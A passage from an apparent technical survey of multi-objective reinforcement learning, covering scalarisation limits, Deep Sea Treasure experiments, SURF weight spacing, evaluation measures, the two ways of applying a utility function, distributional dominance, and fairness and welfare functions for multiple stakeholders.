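The bonus also biases the result, because it rewards randomising in states where one action is clearly better. With $\alpha = 5$ and equal weights, the two entries add up to 13.7, versus 14.5 anywhere on the edge. A user who cares only about the first objective gets 10.0 instead of 12.5. Even with $\alpha = 0.5$, the policy at a weight of 0.4 scores 7.16 on the user's own weighted sum, when 7.4 was achievable.

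Lu and colleagues built this idea into CAPQL (concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning), a neural-network method that takes the weights as an input. They tested it on four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator (Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Humanoid), splitting the usual single reward into its components. They compared it with Envelope Q-learning and with the weight-conditioned network by Abels and others, training each method five times and testing it on ten random weightings. CAPQL earned more reward on all four robots, learned faster, and varied much less between runs than a version of Envelope Q-learning adapted to continuous actions. On Hopper, they varied $\alpha$ from 0.02 to 0.8. Larger values made training faster and steadier, but final performance fell at 0.8.

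One explanation is that a network learns a smooth target more easily than one that jumps from (6.5, 8) to (12.5, 2) at a single weight. Another is that the bonus makes the agent explore more. The experiment does not separate the two. It also provides little evidence about compromises on the edges, because the reported score is the average weighted sum at random weights, and a method that returned only the corners could get the highest possible score. The weights stayed within 22.5 degrees of equal weighting, so the test did not cover users with extreme preferences.

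### Deep Sea Treasure

If policies must be deterministic, the shape of the front can also cause a gap. Researchers often study this with Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid game that Peter Vamplew and others introduced. A submarine looks for one of ten treasures on the sea floor. Each move subtracts 1 from the time objective, and treasures further away are worth more. In the original version, the front bends inwards, as it does at the mixed mining site C.

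In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) compared three multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) methods on this version: Q-learning that chooses actions by a weighted sum, Q-learning that chooses them by a Tchebycheff score, and Pareto Q-learning. They ran the first two with 11 weightings, from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1, for 400,000 steps each, with a discount factor of 0.9. They repeated everything ten times.

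The table shows which treasures each method found. The column for an exact Tchebycheff solver is calculated from the treasure values, with the ideal point set 4 above the best value on each objective, as in the experiment.

| Treasure | Moves | Discounted value vector | Weighted sum | Tchebycheff | Exact Tchebycheff solver, same weights | Pareto Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1.00, −1.00) | found | found | found | found |
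| 2 | 3 | (1.62, −2.71) | – | some runs | – | found |
| 3 | 5 | (1.97, −4.10) | – | most runs | – | found |
| 5 | 7 | (2.66, −5.22) | – | – | found | found |
| 8 | 8 | (3.83, −5.70) | – | – | – | found |
| 16 | 9 | (6.89, −6.13) | – | – | found | found |
| 24 | 13 | (6.78, −7.46) | – | – | – | – |
| 50 | 14 | (12.71, −7.71) | – | – | found | found |
| 74 | 17 | (13.71, −8.33) | – | some runs | – | found |
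| 124 | 19 | (18.61, −8.65) | found | found | found | found |

Pareto Q-learning found all nine points on the Pareto front in Shah and Jeewa's experiment. They report that it missed one of ten solutions, the treasure worth 24, but with this discount factor the treasure worth 16 is better on both objectives, so the treasure worth 24 is not on the front.

The weighted sum found two of the nine, which is the most it could find with deterministic policies. The other seven lie below the straight line between the nearest treasure and the deepest one, so more training or a finer grid of weights would not have found them. The nearest is best when the weight on treasure is below about 0.30, and the deepest is best above that. These two policies form a complete convex coverage set.

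Suitable weights can select any of the nine, so the shape does not explain the Tchebycheff result. The choice of weights is part of the problem, since even an exact solver would find only five treasures at these 11 settings. The learner found only three, and not always the same three. It applies the score separately at each square, which is unreliable because nonlinear scores do not add up over time. Too little training is a less likely cause, because the results stopped changing after about 150,000 of the 400,000 steps.

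Pareto Q-learning settled after about 60,000 steps. The other two methods trained separately for each weighting, so 150,000 steps for each of the 11 weightings adds up to 1.65 million.

Both scalarised methods also found solutions during training and later lost them. Shah and Jeewa suggest that the scores favour certain regions of the front. But they counted only the policies that the learners held at each evaluation. Recording every undominated policy found so far would have prevented these losses and could have given the weighted-sum learner some treasures that no weighting selects.

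The other test, Four-Room, is harder to interpret. An agent collects three kinds of shape, each a separate objective, on its way to a goal. The true front is unknown, and there were too many states for Pareto Q-learning. With 64 weightings and 800,000 steps each, the weighted sum did better this time, reaching a hypervolume of 71.4 against 49 for the Tchebycheff score. It also found more solutions (14 against 11 in the text, 12 against 9 in the results table). The weighted sum was still finding new solutions after 600,000 steps, so it may have needed more training. The Tchebycheff learner stopped finding them at about 400,000, which again suggests a problem with the learner. Without the true front, we cannot tell how many policies either method missed because of the front's shape.

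Changing the treasure values can make the front bulge outwards, so that weighted sums can select its policies. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Terekhov and Gulcehre, 2024) used such a version to train a single network on random weighted sums. After about 100,000 steps, the network covered the front well. The few stray points came from weightings that almost ignored fuel, the time objective in this version. This fits the explanation that the front's shape affects whether weighted sums find the compromise policies, although the learner was different too.

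### Evenly spaced weights

Even when weighted sums can reach the whole front, evenly spaced weights usually give unevenly spaced policies. Shah and Jeewa cite a 1997 paper by Indraneel Das and John Dennis on this drawback. The weights set the slope of the line that touches the front at the chosen policy, so the spacing of the policies depends on how the front curves. A tiny change in weight moves the policy a long way where the front is nearly straight, while even a large change barely moves it where the front bends sharply. These effects are most extreme at straight edges and corners, respectively.

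Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, correct for this when there are two objectives. SURF (Sampling Uniformly along the Pareto Front) measures how far the value vector $\mathbf{V}$ travels along the front as the weight rises from 0 to $w$, and divides by the total length:

$$s(w) = \int_0^w \left\| \frac{d\mathbf{V}}{dp} \right\| dp, \qquad \Phi(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(1)}$$

If $\Phi$ were known, the weights $w_n = \Phi^{-1}(n/N)$ would divide the front into $N$ pieces of equal length. In most problems it is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it while training:

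1. Start with evenly spaced weights and train a policy for each one for a limited number of steps.
2. Measure the straight-line distances between neighbouring value vectors. Their running total approximates $s$.
3. Fit a smooth increasing curve through these totals, and move the current estimate of $\Phi$ part of the way towards it.
4. Read off new weights from the estimate, and continue training from the existing policies.

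Jiang and colleagues prove that the error in $\Phi$ shrinks to a floor proportional to $1/N^2$, where $N$ is the number of policies. The proof requires the best policy to change smoothly with the weight, a condition that fails on a front made of corners and edges. In their reinforcement learning tests, a penalty for departing from a reference policy provides the smoothness, much as the bonus does in CAPQL. In the two-state example with $\alpha = 0.5$, weights of about 0.431, 0.5 and 0.569 divide the longer edge into quarters. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the weights would be 0.493, 0.5 and 0.507. An algorithm could find these, but a user would be unlikely to guess them.

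The experiments compared SURF with evenly spaced weights and with optimistic linear support, giving each method the same total amount of training. The tasks included Deep Sea Treasure with randomised policies, Fishwood, in which an agent divides its time between fishing and collecting wood, and Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill quickly with few pushes in one direction. The gap ratio is the longest gap between neighbouring policies divided by the shortest, so 1 means perfectly even spacing. The hypervolumes are in different units for each task.

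| Task | Measure | Even weights | Optimistic linear support | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Hypervolume | 1.83 | 3.69 | 3.87 |
| | Gap ratio | 17.2 | 26.9 | 1.45 |
| Fishwood | Hypervolume | 2.40 | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| | Gap ratio | 1.75 | 2.49 | 1.12 |
| Mountain Car | Hypervolume | 0.89 | 0.35 | 1.11 |
| | Gap ratio | 75.0 | 9.5 | 3.75 |

On Deep Sea Treasure, evenly spaced weights achieved less than half the hypervolume that SURF did with the same scoring rule, so poor spacing alone can look like a failure of weighted sums. Optimistic linear support came close to SURF's hypervolume despite its very uneven spacing, because it searches for weights where the score could still improve. The Mountain Car results varied so much between runs that the exact ratios mean little.

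Better spacing cannot recover policies that no weighting selects. Jiang and colleagues also tried two test curves that bend inwards, and evenly spaced weighted sums returned only the two endpoints of each. Tchebycheff scores returned 16 distinct points, and SURF then spaced them almost perfectly evenly.

### How the evaluation measures favour one set

Researchers usually compare methods by hypervolume or by expected utility, which here means the weighted sum a user would get, averaged over many weightings. Expected utility favours the convex coverage set, because adding a policy that isn't best under any weighting can't raise the average. Adding such a policy does increase hypervolume, but by an amount that depends on the reference point.

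The table compares three sets of policies for Deep Sea Treasure, with expected utility averaged over all weights from 0 to 1. The reference point has a treasure value of 0 and a time value of either −50, as in Shah and Jeewa's experiment, or −10.

| Policies available | Hypervolume from −50 | Hypervolume from −10 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest and deepest treasures only | 777 | 33 | 6.14 |
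| All nine undominated treasures | 802 | 57 | 6.14 |
| Nearest and deepest, with lotteries between them | 845 | 100 | 6.14 |

With the reference point at −50, the two extreme policies get 97% of the full front's hypervolume, which makes the seven missing compromises look unimportant, but with it at −10 they get only 57%. Expected utility is the same for all three sets. If we count lotteries between policies, the two extremes have a larger hypervolume than all nine treasures together, so a comparison between deterministic and randomised policies partly measures whether the evaluator allowed randomising.

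Terekhov and Gulcehre saw this on Minecart, where the goals are to collect two kinds of ore and save fuel. In the version with random ore yields, their best method had a higher hypervolume than Envelope Q-learning (133 against 105) but a lower expected utility (0.27 against 0.34). They attribute part of their advantage in hypervolume to evaluating randomised policies, while Envelope Q-learning used deterministic ones. In the version with fixed yields, a Pareto conditioned network scored between the two methods on both measures.

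Shah and Jeewa also report the average distance from each point on a reference front to the nearest policy found. This measure favours whichever set supplied the reference front. Pareto Q-learning's distance was 0.137, nearly all of it from the dominated treasure it correctly left out. Jiang and colleagues built their reference front for Deep Sea Treasure with SURF itself, which probably helped SURF on this measure. Sparsity, another common measure, rewards small gaps between neighbouring policies, so a method can do well by finding a tight cluster and missing the rest of the front. In Four-Room, the weighted sum had the better sparsity partly because its solutions were clustered.

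Listing which policies on the front each method found is more informative than any of these scores, at least for problems small enough to solve exactly.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The experiments so far often change several things at once. Terekhov and Gulcehre changed both the front and the learner, and CAPQL's bonus changes both the target and the exploration. A clearer test would use one small task with a known front, such as Deep Sea Treasure, and vary the treasure values, the weights, the permission to randomise, the solver and the amount of training separately. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

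| If policies are missing because of | Then we should see |
|---|---|
| The shape of the front | An exact solver restricted to deterministic policies misses them at every weighting, and finds them when new treasure values make the front bulge outwards |
| Ties | An exact solver that may randomise returns only corners, and a small bonus for randomising fills in the edges |
| The spacing of the weights | An exact solver finds them once the weights are finer or better placed |
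| The learner | An exact solver finds them at the same weights, but the learner misses them however long it trains |
| The training budget | The learner finds them after more steps |

The experiment should also record every undominated policy found during training, so that a policy the learner found and then lost does not count as one it never found. To separate the two explanations for CAPQL's results, one group of agents could receive the bonus as part of its reward, while another explores just as randomly without the bonus.

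For the original Deep Sea Treasure, arithmetic shows that an exact solver would find two treasures with the weighted sum and five with the Tchebycheff score across Shah and Jeewa's 11 weightings. The next step would be to train their Tchebycheff learner for ten times as long. If it then found all five, its earlier failure would have been due to too little training. If it still found three, the problem would be how it applies the score.

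## Is a lottery between extreme policies an acceptable compromise?

When no weighting selects a compromise, a supporter of the convex coverage set can still propose a lottery between extreme policies. A fair draw between A = (10, 0) and B = (0, 10) averages (5, 5), which beats C = (4, 4), but each trip brings back only one mineral. The lottery is therefore a compromise only if the owner cares about the average over many trips rather than the result of each one.

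### Two ways to apply a utility function

Let $\mathbf{R}^{\pi}$ be the total reward vector that policy $\pi$ earns in one episode. It varies from episode to episode, and its average is the value vector $\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$. A utility function $u$ can score the policy in two ways:

$$\text{utility of the expected return: } u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}^{\pi}]\big) \qquad\qquad \text{expected utility of the return: } \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{R}^{\pi})\big]$$

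Researchers usually call the utility of the expected return "scalarised expected returns" and the expected utility of the return "expected scalarised returns". According to Hayes and colleagues, most work on multi-objective reinforcement learning uses the first.

If utility is the smaller of the two entries, the two criteria rank the lottery and C in opposite orders:

| Policy | Totals in one episode | Average totals | Utility of the expected return | Expected utility of the return |
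|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Fair draw between A and B | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| C | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

Changing the odds of the draw does not help. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the expected utilities of the policies it draws from:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{R}^{\text{mix}})\big] = p_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{R}^{\pi_1})\big] + \dots + p_m\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{R}^{\pi_m})\big]$$

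For a user who judges single episodes, a lottery never scores higher than the best policy in it, so this user loses nothing by refusing lotteries. The mixture construction, which lets a convex coverage set serve users with nonlinear utilities, fails for this user because every lottery over {A, B} scores 0.

A lottery can also have higher utility when each episode is scored separately than when its average return is scored. If the owner needs a full load of one mineral and doesn't mind which, utility is the larger entry in the return vector. The lottery then scores 10 on every trip, while its average return of (5, 5) scores 5.

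The two criteria always give the same score when the utility is a weighted sum, because $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{R}^{\pi}] = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}^{\pi}]$. With equal weights, the draw scores 5 and C scores 4 under both criteria.

Even without lotteries between policies, the Pareto set can leave out the policy a user prefers, because the environment can also be random. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient who wants a treatment to be both effective and comfortable. One treatment turns out either (1, 0) or (0, 1), with equal probability. Another gives (0.45, 0.45) for certain. The risky treatment averages (0.5, 0.5), so it dominates the safe one and excludes it from the Pareto set. But if the patient's utility is the product of effectiveness and comfort, the patient prefers the safe treatment, which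 has a utility of 0.2025, to the risky one, which always has a utility of 0.

### Remembering what has been collected

An agent judged on single episodes may also need to remember its rewards. The table scores the earlier example from Roijers and colleagues, with equally likely histories of (5, 0) and (3, 3) and utility equal to the smaller total:

| Policy | Totals after (5, 0) | Totals after (3, 3) | Utility of the expected return | Expected utility of the return |
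|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take (4, 4) | (9, 4) | (7, 7) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Always take (0, 5) | (5, 5) | (3, 8) | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a fair coin | (9, 4) or (5, 5) | (7, 7) or (3, 8) | 6 | 4.75 |
| Take (0, 5) after (5, 0), and (4, 4) after (3, 3) | (5, 5) | (7, 7) | 6 | 6 |

When each episode counts separately, the coin toss does worse than always taking (4, 4), and only the policy with memory still scores 6.

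Memory also makes standard algorithms usable again. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, add the running total $\mathbf{z}_t$ to the state and pay the agent, at each step, for the increase in utility:

$$r_t = \gamma^{-t}\big[u(\mathbf{z}_{t+1}) - u(\mathbf{z}_t)\big]$$

The factor $\gamma^{-t}$ cancels the discounting, so the scalar rewards over an episode add up to the final utility minus the starting utility. Without discounting, an agent that collects (5, 0) and then (0, 5) receives scalar rewards of 0 and then 5. Any ordinary single-reward learner can maximise this total, though, as usual, this requires many more states.

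### Candidates chosen by their whole distributions

If the utility function is unknown, we again need a set of candidate policies. Two policies with the same value vector can now differ in utility, so the set has to depend on the whole distribution of returns. In 2021, Hayes and colleagues wrote that nobody had defined a coverage set for this criterion, but several definitions have appeared since.

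The one that Cai and colleagues use is the safest. One distribution dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that never falls when a reward rises. With finitely many outcomes, this means that we can pair equal shares of probability from the two policies so that the first policy's outcome is at least as good on every objective in every pair. The undominated policies include the whole Pareto set and every policy that is best under some strictly increasing utility function. In the mining problem, C and the fair draw are both undominated, because C has the higher expected utility when utility is the smaller total, and the draw has the higher expected utility when utility is the sum.

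Röpke and colleagues use a test that is easier to compute. It compares policies by the probability that both totals end up at or below a given pair of levels. One policy dominates another if its probability is never higher, whatever the levels, and its distribution is also strictly better on at least one objective taken alone. The policies that no other policy dominates form the distributional undominated set, which contains the Pareto set. A smaller, convex version also excludes policies that are dominated by a lottery over the others. This version contains the convex hull but can, in theory, miss part of the Pareto set.

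This test can discard a policy that somebody wants. Röpke later gave an example with two policies that have the same averages:

| Policy | Possible totals | Average of the smaller total |
|---|---|---|
| X | (2, 4) with probability 2/3, (4, 2) with probability 1/3 | 2 |
| Y | (2, 2), (2, 4) or (4, 4), each with probability 1/3 | 2.67 |

X is never more likely than Y to end up at or below both levels, but an owner who cares about the smaller of the two mineral totals prefers Y. X does not eliminate Y here because both have the same distribution for each mineral taken alone. If X yielded 0.1 tonnes more of each mineral, it would pass the full test and eliminate Y, even though the smaller of its two totals would average only 2.1.

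The guarantee that Röpke and colleagues prove covers two objectives and utility functions with

$$\frac{\partial^2 u(x_1, x_2)}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2} \le 0$$

Extra units of one objective are then worth no more when the other objective is high than when it is low. Such a user never prefers a fair draw between (10, 10) and (0, 0) to a fair draw between (10, 0) and (0, 10). The sum of the square roots is one such utility. It is 4 for C and 3.16 for A, B or any draw between them, so this user prefers C. But an owner who cares about the smaller total prefers the draw that includes (10, 10), and so does the patient who multiplies effectiveness by comfort. The guarantee therefore does not cover this patient, whose case motivates the method, although the test does keep the safe treatment in that example. Röpke still recommends the weaker test because it takes less computation and leaves fewer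 candidates.

Even so, many candidates remain. Röpke and colleagues extended Pareto Q-learning to store distributions and ran it on random problems with two objectives:

| States | Distributional undominated set | Share in the convex version | Share in the Pareto set | Share in the convex hull | Average run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 96% | 40% | 36% | 81 seconds |
| 10 | 372 | 61% | 6% | 3% | 1.8 hours |
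| 15 | 639 | 53% | 3% | 1% | 17 hours |

These sizes are approximate because the algorithm merged similar distributions whenever a stored set grew too large. Hundreds of distributions are too many to read through, so a person who judges single episodes has more reason than others to describe their utility function in advance.

### A guarantee for a known utility function

Once the utility function is known, the task is to find one good policy. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give an algorithm with a proven error bound. It works backwards from the end of an episode of $T$ steps. Let $V(s, \mathbf{z}, t)$ be the best expected utility from state $s$ with running total $\mathbf{z}$ and $t$ steps left. At the end, $V(s, \mathbf{z}, 0) = u(\mathbf{z})$, and before that

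$$V(s, \mathbf{z}, t) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\; V\big(s',\ \mathbf{z} + \gamma^{T-t}\,\mathbf{r}(s,a),\ t-1\big)$$

There can be far too many running totals to store, so the algorithm rounds each entry down to a multiple of some spacing $\alpha$. With $d$ objectives, rounding loses at most $\alpha$ per objective per step, or $Td\alpha$ over the whole episode. Suppose that changing the totals by less than $\delta$, added up over the objectives, changes utility by less than $\varepsilon$. With $\alpha = \delta/(Td)$, the resulting policy is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible expected utility. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, the computation grows as

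$$S^2 A\left(\frac{d\,T^2}{\delta}\right)^{d}$$

This is polynomial in the number of states, actions and steps, but exponential in the number of objectives. The proof assumes that taking a given action in a given state always gives the same reward, between 0 and 1 on each objective, though transitions may be random. It also assumes a continuous utility function, which excludes sharp thresholds such as the mining clients' minimum of 3 tonnes.

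The guarantee requires a very fine grid. For the smaller of two totals over 100 steps, an error of at most 1 requires a spacing of 0.005, which gives about 400 million pairs of totals for every state and step. In the experiments, Peng and colleagues used a spacing of 1, which gives about 10,000. A taxi had 100 steps to serve several queues of passengers, and each queue was a separate objective. The table compares the algorithm with the best of four other methods:

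| Queues | Smaller total: new algorithm | Smaller total: best other method | Geometric mean: new algorithm | Geometric mean: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 4.07 | 7.56 | 6.41 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.03 | 5.00 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 0.63 | 2.19 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 1.70 | 0.00 | 2.31 | 1.18 |

With more than two queues, "smaller total" means the smallest total. An equally weighted sum always scored 0 on both measures because it left at least one queue with no rides. For two queues, serving each queue in turn for a fixed time did better on the smaller total than the new algorithm. An exactly optimal policy could not have scored lower, so the coarse grid may explain the result.

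### Fair chances and fair outcomes

The choice between the two criteria becomes a moral one when the objectives are different people's welfare. If each entry is one person's welfare, the fair draw gives each person a 50% chance of 10, while C gives each person 4 for certain.

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that society must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities if everyone's preferences over lotteries, and society's own, obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and if society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is. Peter Diamond, another economist, objected in 1967 that such a sum ignores fair chances. With equal weights, giving a benefit to one of two people for certain is exactly as good as tossing a coin to decide who gets it, yet the coin toss seems better because it gives both people a chance.

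| Rule | A for certain | Fair draw between A and B | C for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with equal weights (Harsanyi) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Smaller expected welfare (fair chances) | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Expected smaller welfare (fair outcomes) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each of the two fairness rules violates one of Harsanyi's assumptions. The rule for fair chances is inconsistent with expected utility theory, because it scores A and B at 0 but a draw between them at 5. The rule for fair outcomes goes against both people's preferences, because it ranks C above the draw even though each person expects 5 from the draw and 4 from C.

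A supporter of Harsanyi can reply to Diamond that being passed over without a chance is itself a harm. If we count that harm in the second person's welfare, the weighted sum is higher for the draw than for A for certain, which matches Diamond's preference.

Valuing fair chances also creates a problem after the toss. Once the coin has selected A, A scores 0 under the rule and a second toss scores 5, so a planner who reconsiders would keep tossing. Mark Machina answered this in 1989 with the example of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of two children gets a treat. If the loser asks for another toss, she can reply that the child has already had a fair chance. An artificial agent can use this reasoning only if it remembers the draw. If it replans after each step and considers only future rewards, it would toss again.

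Supporters of fair outcomes have to explain why they would overrule two people who both want the draw. Their best reply is that the two agree only because neither knows who will lose, whereas the planner knows that somebody will end up with nothing and would have been better off with C. This seems convincing when the loser would go hungry, but less so when the benefit is indivisible, such as a single donor kidney. In that case, their rule gives no reason to prefer a coin toss to simply picking someone. Averaging the two fairness scores handles both cases, since C then scores 4, the draw 2.5 and A 0.

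### When results can offset each other

For a single user, facts about the decision usually determine which criterion fits. The mining clients, for example, renew their contracts only if they receive at least 3 tonnes. If they decide after every shipment, C earns 18 per trip and the draw only 15. But if they decide on the average over many shipments, the draw earns close to 20, because each client receives about 5 tonnes per shipment and both renew.

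The number of trips matters too. Suppose the company draws afresh before each of $n$ trips, and utility is the smaller of the two average yields per trip. For an even number of trips, the expected utility is

$$5\left(1 - \binom{n}{n/2}\,2^{-n}\right)$$

| Trips | Fresh draw before each trip | C every time | Alternating between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 3.13 | 4 | 5 |
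| 10 | 3.77 | 4 | 5 |
| 16 | 4.02 | 4 | 5 |
| 100 | 4.60 | 4 | 5 |

The lottery is better than C only from the sixteenth trip onwards, and alternating between A and B is better than both from the start. If a surplus on one trip can make up for a shortage on another, the company should usually alternate rather than use a lottery. A lottery is useful mainly when nobody can keep track of which policy is due next.

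Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, illustrate the difference with commuters. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, while a train costs 5 and takes 30. Someone with a monthly budget who has to be on time on three days out of four can take the taxi on those days and the train on the rest, at an average cost of 16.25 a day. Someone who can never be late has to judge each day separately, and needs the taxi every day if the train is too slow.

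Running a policy many times is not enough reason to judge it by its average return. A hospital may apply the same treatment policy to a thousand patients, but one patient's comfort cannot make up for another's failed treatment. Each patient experiences only one episode, so the hospital should calculate the utility of each patient's result and then average the utilities.

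## Designing rewards for several stakeholders

A hospital can average its patients' utilities if it measures them all on one scale. When each objective is a different group's reward, somebody has to decide when one group's gain justifies another's loss. The designer makes part of that decision early, by choosing which set of policies to compute.

### What each set commits a designer to

Suppose a district can afford one clinic for two towns. Each objective is the number of patients treated from one town, in thousands a year. A clinic in the first town has value A = (10, 0), one in the second has value B = (0, 10), and one between them has value C = (4, 4), because only some of each town's patients make the trip.

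A weighted sum fixes an exchange rate between the towns. With weight $w$ on the first town, one of its patients counts as much as $w/(1-w)$ patients from the second, or 1.5 at $w = 0.6$. The rate is the same whether the clinic treats 9,000 people from a town or none. A designer who returns only the convex coverage set, {A, B}, doesn't have to choose the rate but still assumes that some fixed rate is right. The council then sees only two plans, each of which leaves a town without care, and isn't shown the crossroads plan.

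The assumption is reasonable if every patient counts the same wherever they live, but not if a town's first thousand patients matter more than its tenth thousand, perhaps because the first thousand are emergencies.

Using the Pareto set means assuming only that a plan is better if it helps one town and harms neither. The set therefore includes C, which isn't the best plan at any exchange rate. But being in the set doesn't show that a plan is fair, since A and B are in it too. Whoever picks a plan from the set decides the tradeoff between the towns, which the weights would otherwise have determined.

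Rădulescu and colleagues classify problems with several agents by whose utility counts. A coverage set fits best when everyone shares the same rewards and utility function, as in a company. People with different utility functions can still use a coverage set if they agree, for example through negotiation, to choose only from it. A planner who wants to maximise social welfare but doesn't know people's utilities usually uses mechanism design, which adds payments that make it worthwhile for people to report their utilities honestly. Without such payments, each town in the clinic example does best by claiming that only its own patients matter. Rădulescu and colleagues add that people may be unable to state their utility functions even if they want to be honest.

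### Changing the scale of one group's reward

Multiplying each group's reward by a positive number $c_i$ has the same effect on a weighted sum as changing the weights:

$$\sum_i w_i\,(c_i V_i) \;\propto\; \sum_i w'_i V_i, \qquad w'_i = \frac{w_i c_i}{\sum_j w_j c_j}$$

Suppose a better road raises the crossroads plan to (6, 6), so equal weights now select it. If the first town counts visits instead of patients, and each patient makes two visits, the three plans become (20, 0), (0, 10) and (12, 6). Equal weights then select A, with a score of 10 against 9 for the crossroads. The crossroads has the highest score only when the weight on the first town is between 0.25 and 0.43, instead of between 0.4 and 0.6.

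Rescaling changes neither the full convex coverage set nor the full Pareto set. As $\mathbf{w}$ runs through all the positive weightings, so does $\mathbf{w}'$, so the same policies are optimal for some weighting. Dominance compares each group's return under one policy with the same group's return under another, so it doesn't depend on the units either. Rescaling matters once someone chooses a specific weighting or, as with the mining company's kilograms, a narrower range of weights.

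The Pareto set stays the same if we replace each group's total with any increasing function of it, because the set depends only on how each group ranks the policies. The same replacement can change the convex coverage set. For example, if we take the square root of each total, the original plans become (3.16, 0), (0, 3.16) and (2, 2), and C becomes best for weights between about 0.37 and 0.63. So a designer who knows only how each group ranks the policies doesn't have enough information to compute a convex coverage set.

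Differences in reward scale are a practical problem for language models, where each reward often comes from a separately trained network. In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that the outputs of their own reward models were five times smaller in scale than those of a public one, so they multiplied their own by five. Without that step, equal weights on one of their models and the public model would have acted like weights of 17% and 83%. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) lists this sensitivity to scale among the weaknesses of adding up rewards. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) analyses how transforming learned rewards changes the weights that select a given policy.

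Rescaling every reward to run from 0 to 1 makes the numbers comparable, but it is also a moral choice. If one group could gain at most ten years of life and another at most ten days, those two gains count equally after rescaling.

### Welfare functions as rewards

A designer can combine several rewards into one score without a fixed exchange rate by using a welfare function that gives extra importance to whoever is worst off. The simplest such function takes the smallest entry of the value vector. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that maximising this entry is the same problem as planning for the worst of several possible models of the world. But (4, 4) and (4, 9) have the same smallest entry, so this method can select a dominated policy.

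The generalised Gini welfare function avoids this. It sorts the groups from worst off to best off and gives the largest weight to the worst off:

$$\phi(\mathbf{V}) = \omega_1 V_{(1)} + \dots + \omega_n V_{(n)}, \qquad V_{(1)} \le \dots \le V_{(n)}, \quad \omega_1 > \dots > \omega_n > 0$$

The weights attach to ranks rather than named groups, so swapping the two towns' totals leaves welfare unchanged. Welfare rises whenever any group gains. It also rises when a better-off group gives some of its reward to a worse-off one without falling below it, which is the Pigou–Dalton principle. With weights of 0.8 on the worse-off town and 0.2 on the better-off one, C has a welfare of 4, while A and B each have $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 10 = 2$. C has the highest welfare of the three whenever the weight on the worse-off town is above 0.6.

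Welfare functions do not remove the problem of scale. If a change of units doubles the first town's total, the function may treat the second town as worst off when it isn't. Multiplying the totals together is an exception, because a change of units multiplies every policy's product by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. However, the product depends on what counts as zero.

### Where the fairest policy lies

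A designer might hope to compute the convex coverage set first and look for a fair policy in it afterwards. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this works. Their proposition covers welfare functions that are the smallest of several weighted sums:

$$\phi(\mathbf{V}) = \min_{\sigma}\ \boldsymbol{\omega}_{\sigma} \cdot \mathbf{V}$$

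Here $\boldsymbol{\omega}_{\sigma}$ ranges over every assignment of the weights to the groups. The Gini function has this form because the sum is lowest when the worst-off group gets the largest weight. The proposition is that some policy in the convex coverage set has at least as much welfare as any other policy.

Their proof fixes one assignment of the weights, which turns welfare into an ordinary weighted sum, and notes that the convex coverage set contains a best policy for it. Since this holds for every assignment, they conclude that it holds for the welfare function. The clinic shows the gap:

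| Plan | Value vector | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Gini welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| B | (0, 10) | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fair draw between A and B | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Plan A is best under one assignment and plan B under the other. But welfare is the lower of a plan's two scores, and plan C has higher welfare than either. If the district must choose a single plan, the convex coverage set is {A, B} and the proposition is false.

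If policies may randomise, the conclusion is true, though it needs a different proof. The lowest of several weighted sums is also the lowest over all averages of their weights. Because the value vectors now form a closed, bounded convex set, the minimax theorem lets us swap the order of maximising and minimising:

$$\max_{\mathbf{V}}\ \min_{\mathbf{w}}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V} \;=\; \min_{\mathbf{w}}\ \max_{\mathbf{V}}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}$$

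The fairest value vector is therefore optimal for some average of the reordered weights. In the clinic example, this average is (0.5, 0.5), and the fair draw is optimal for those weights.

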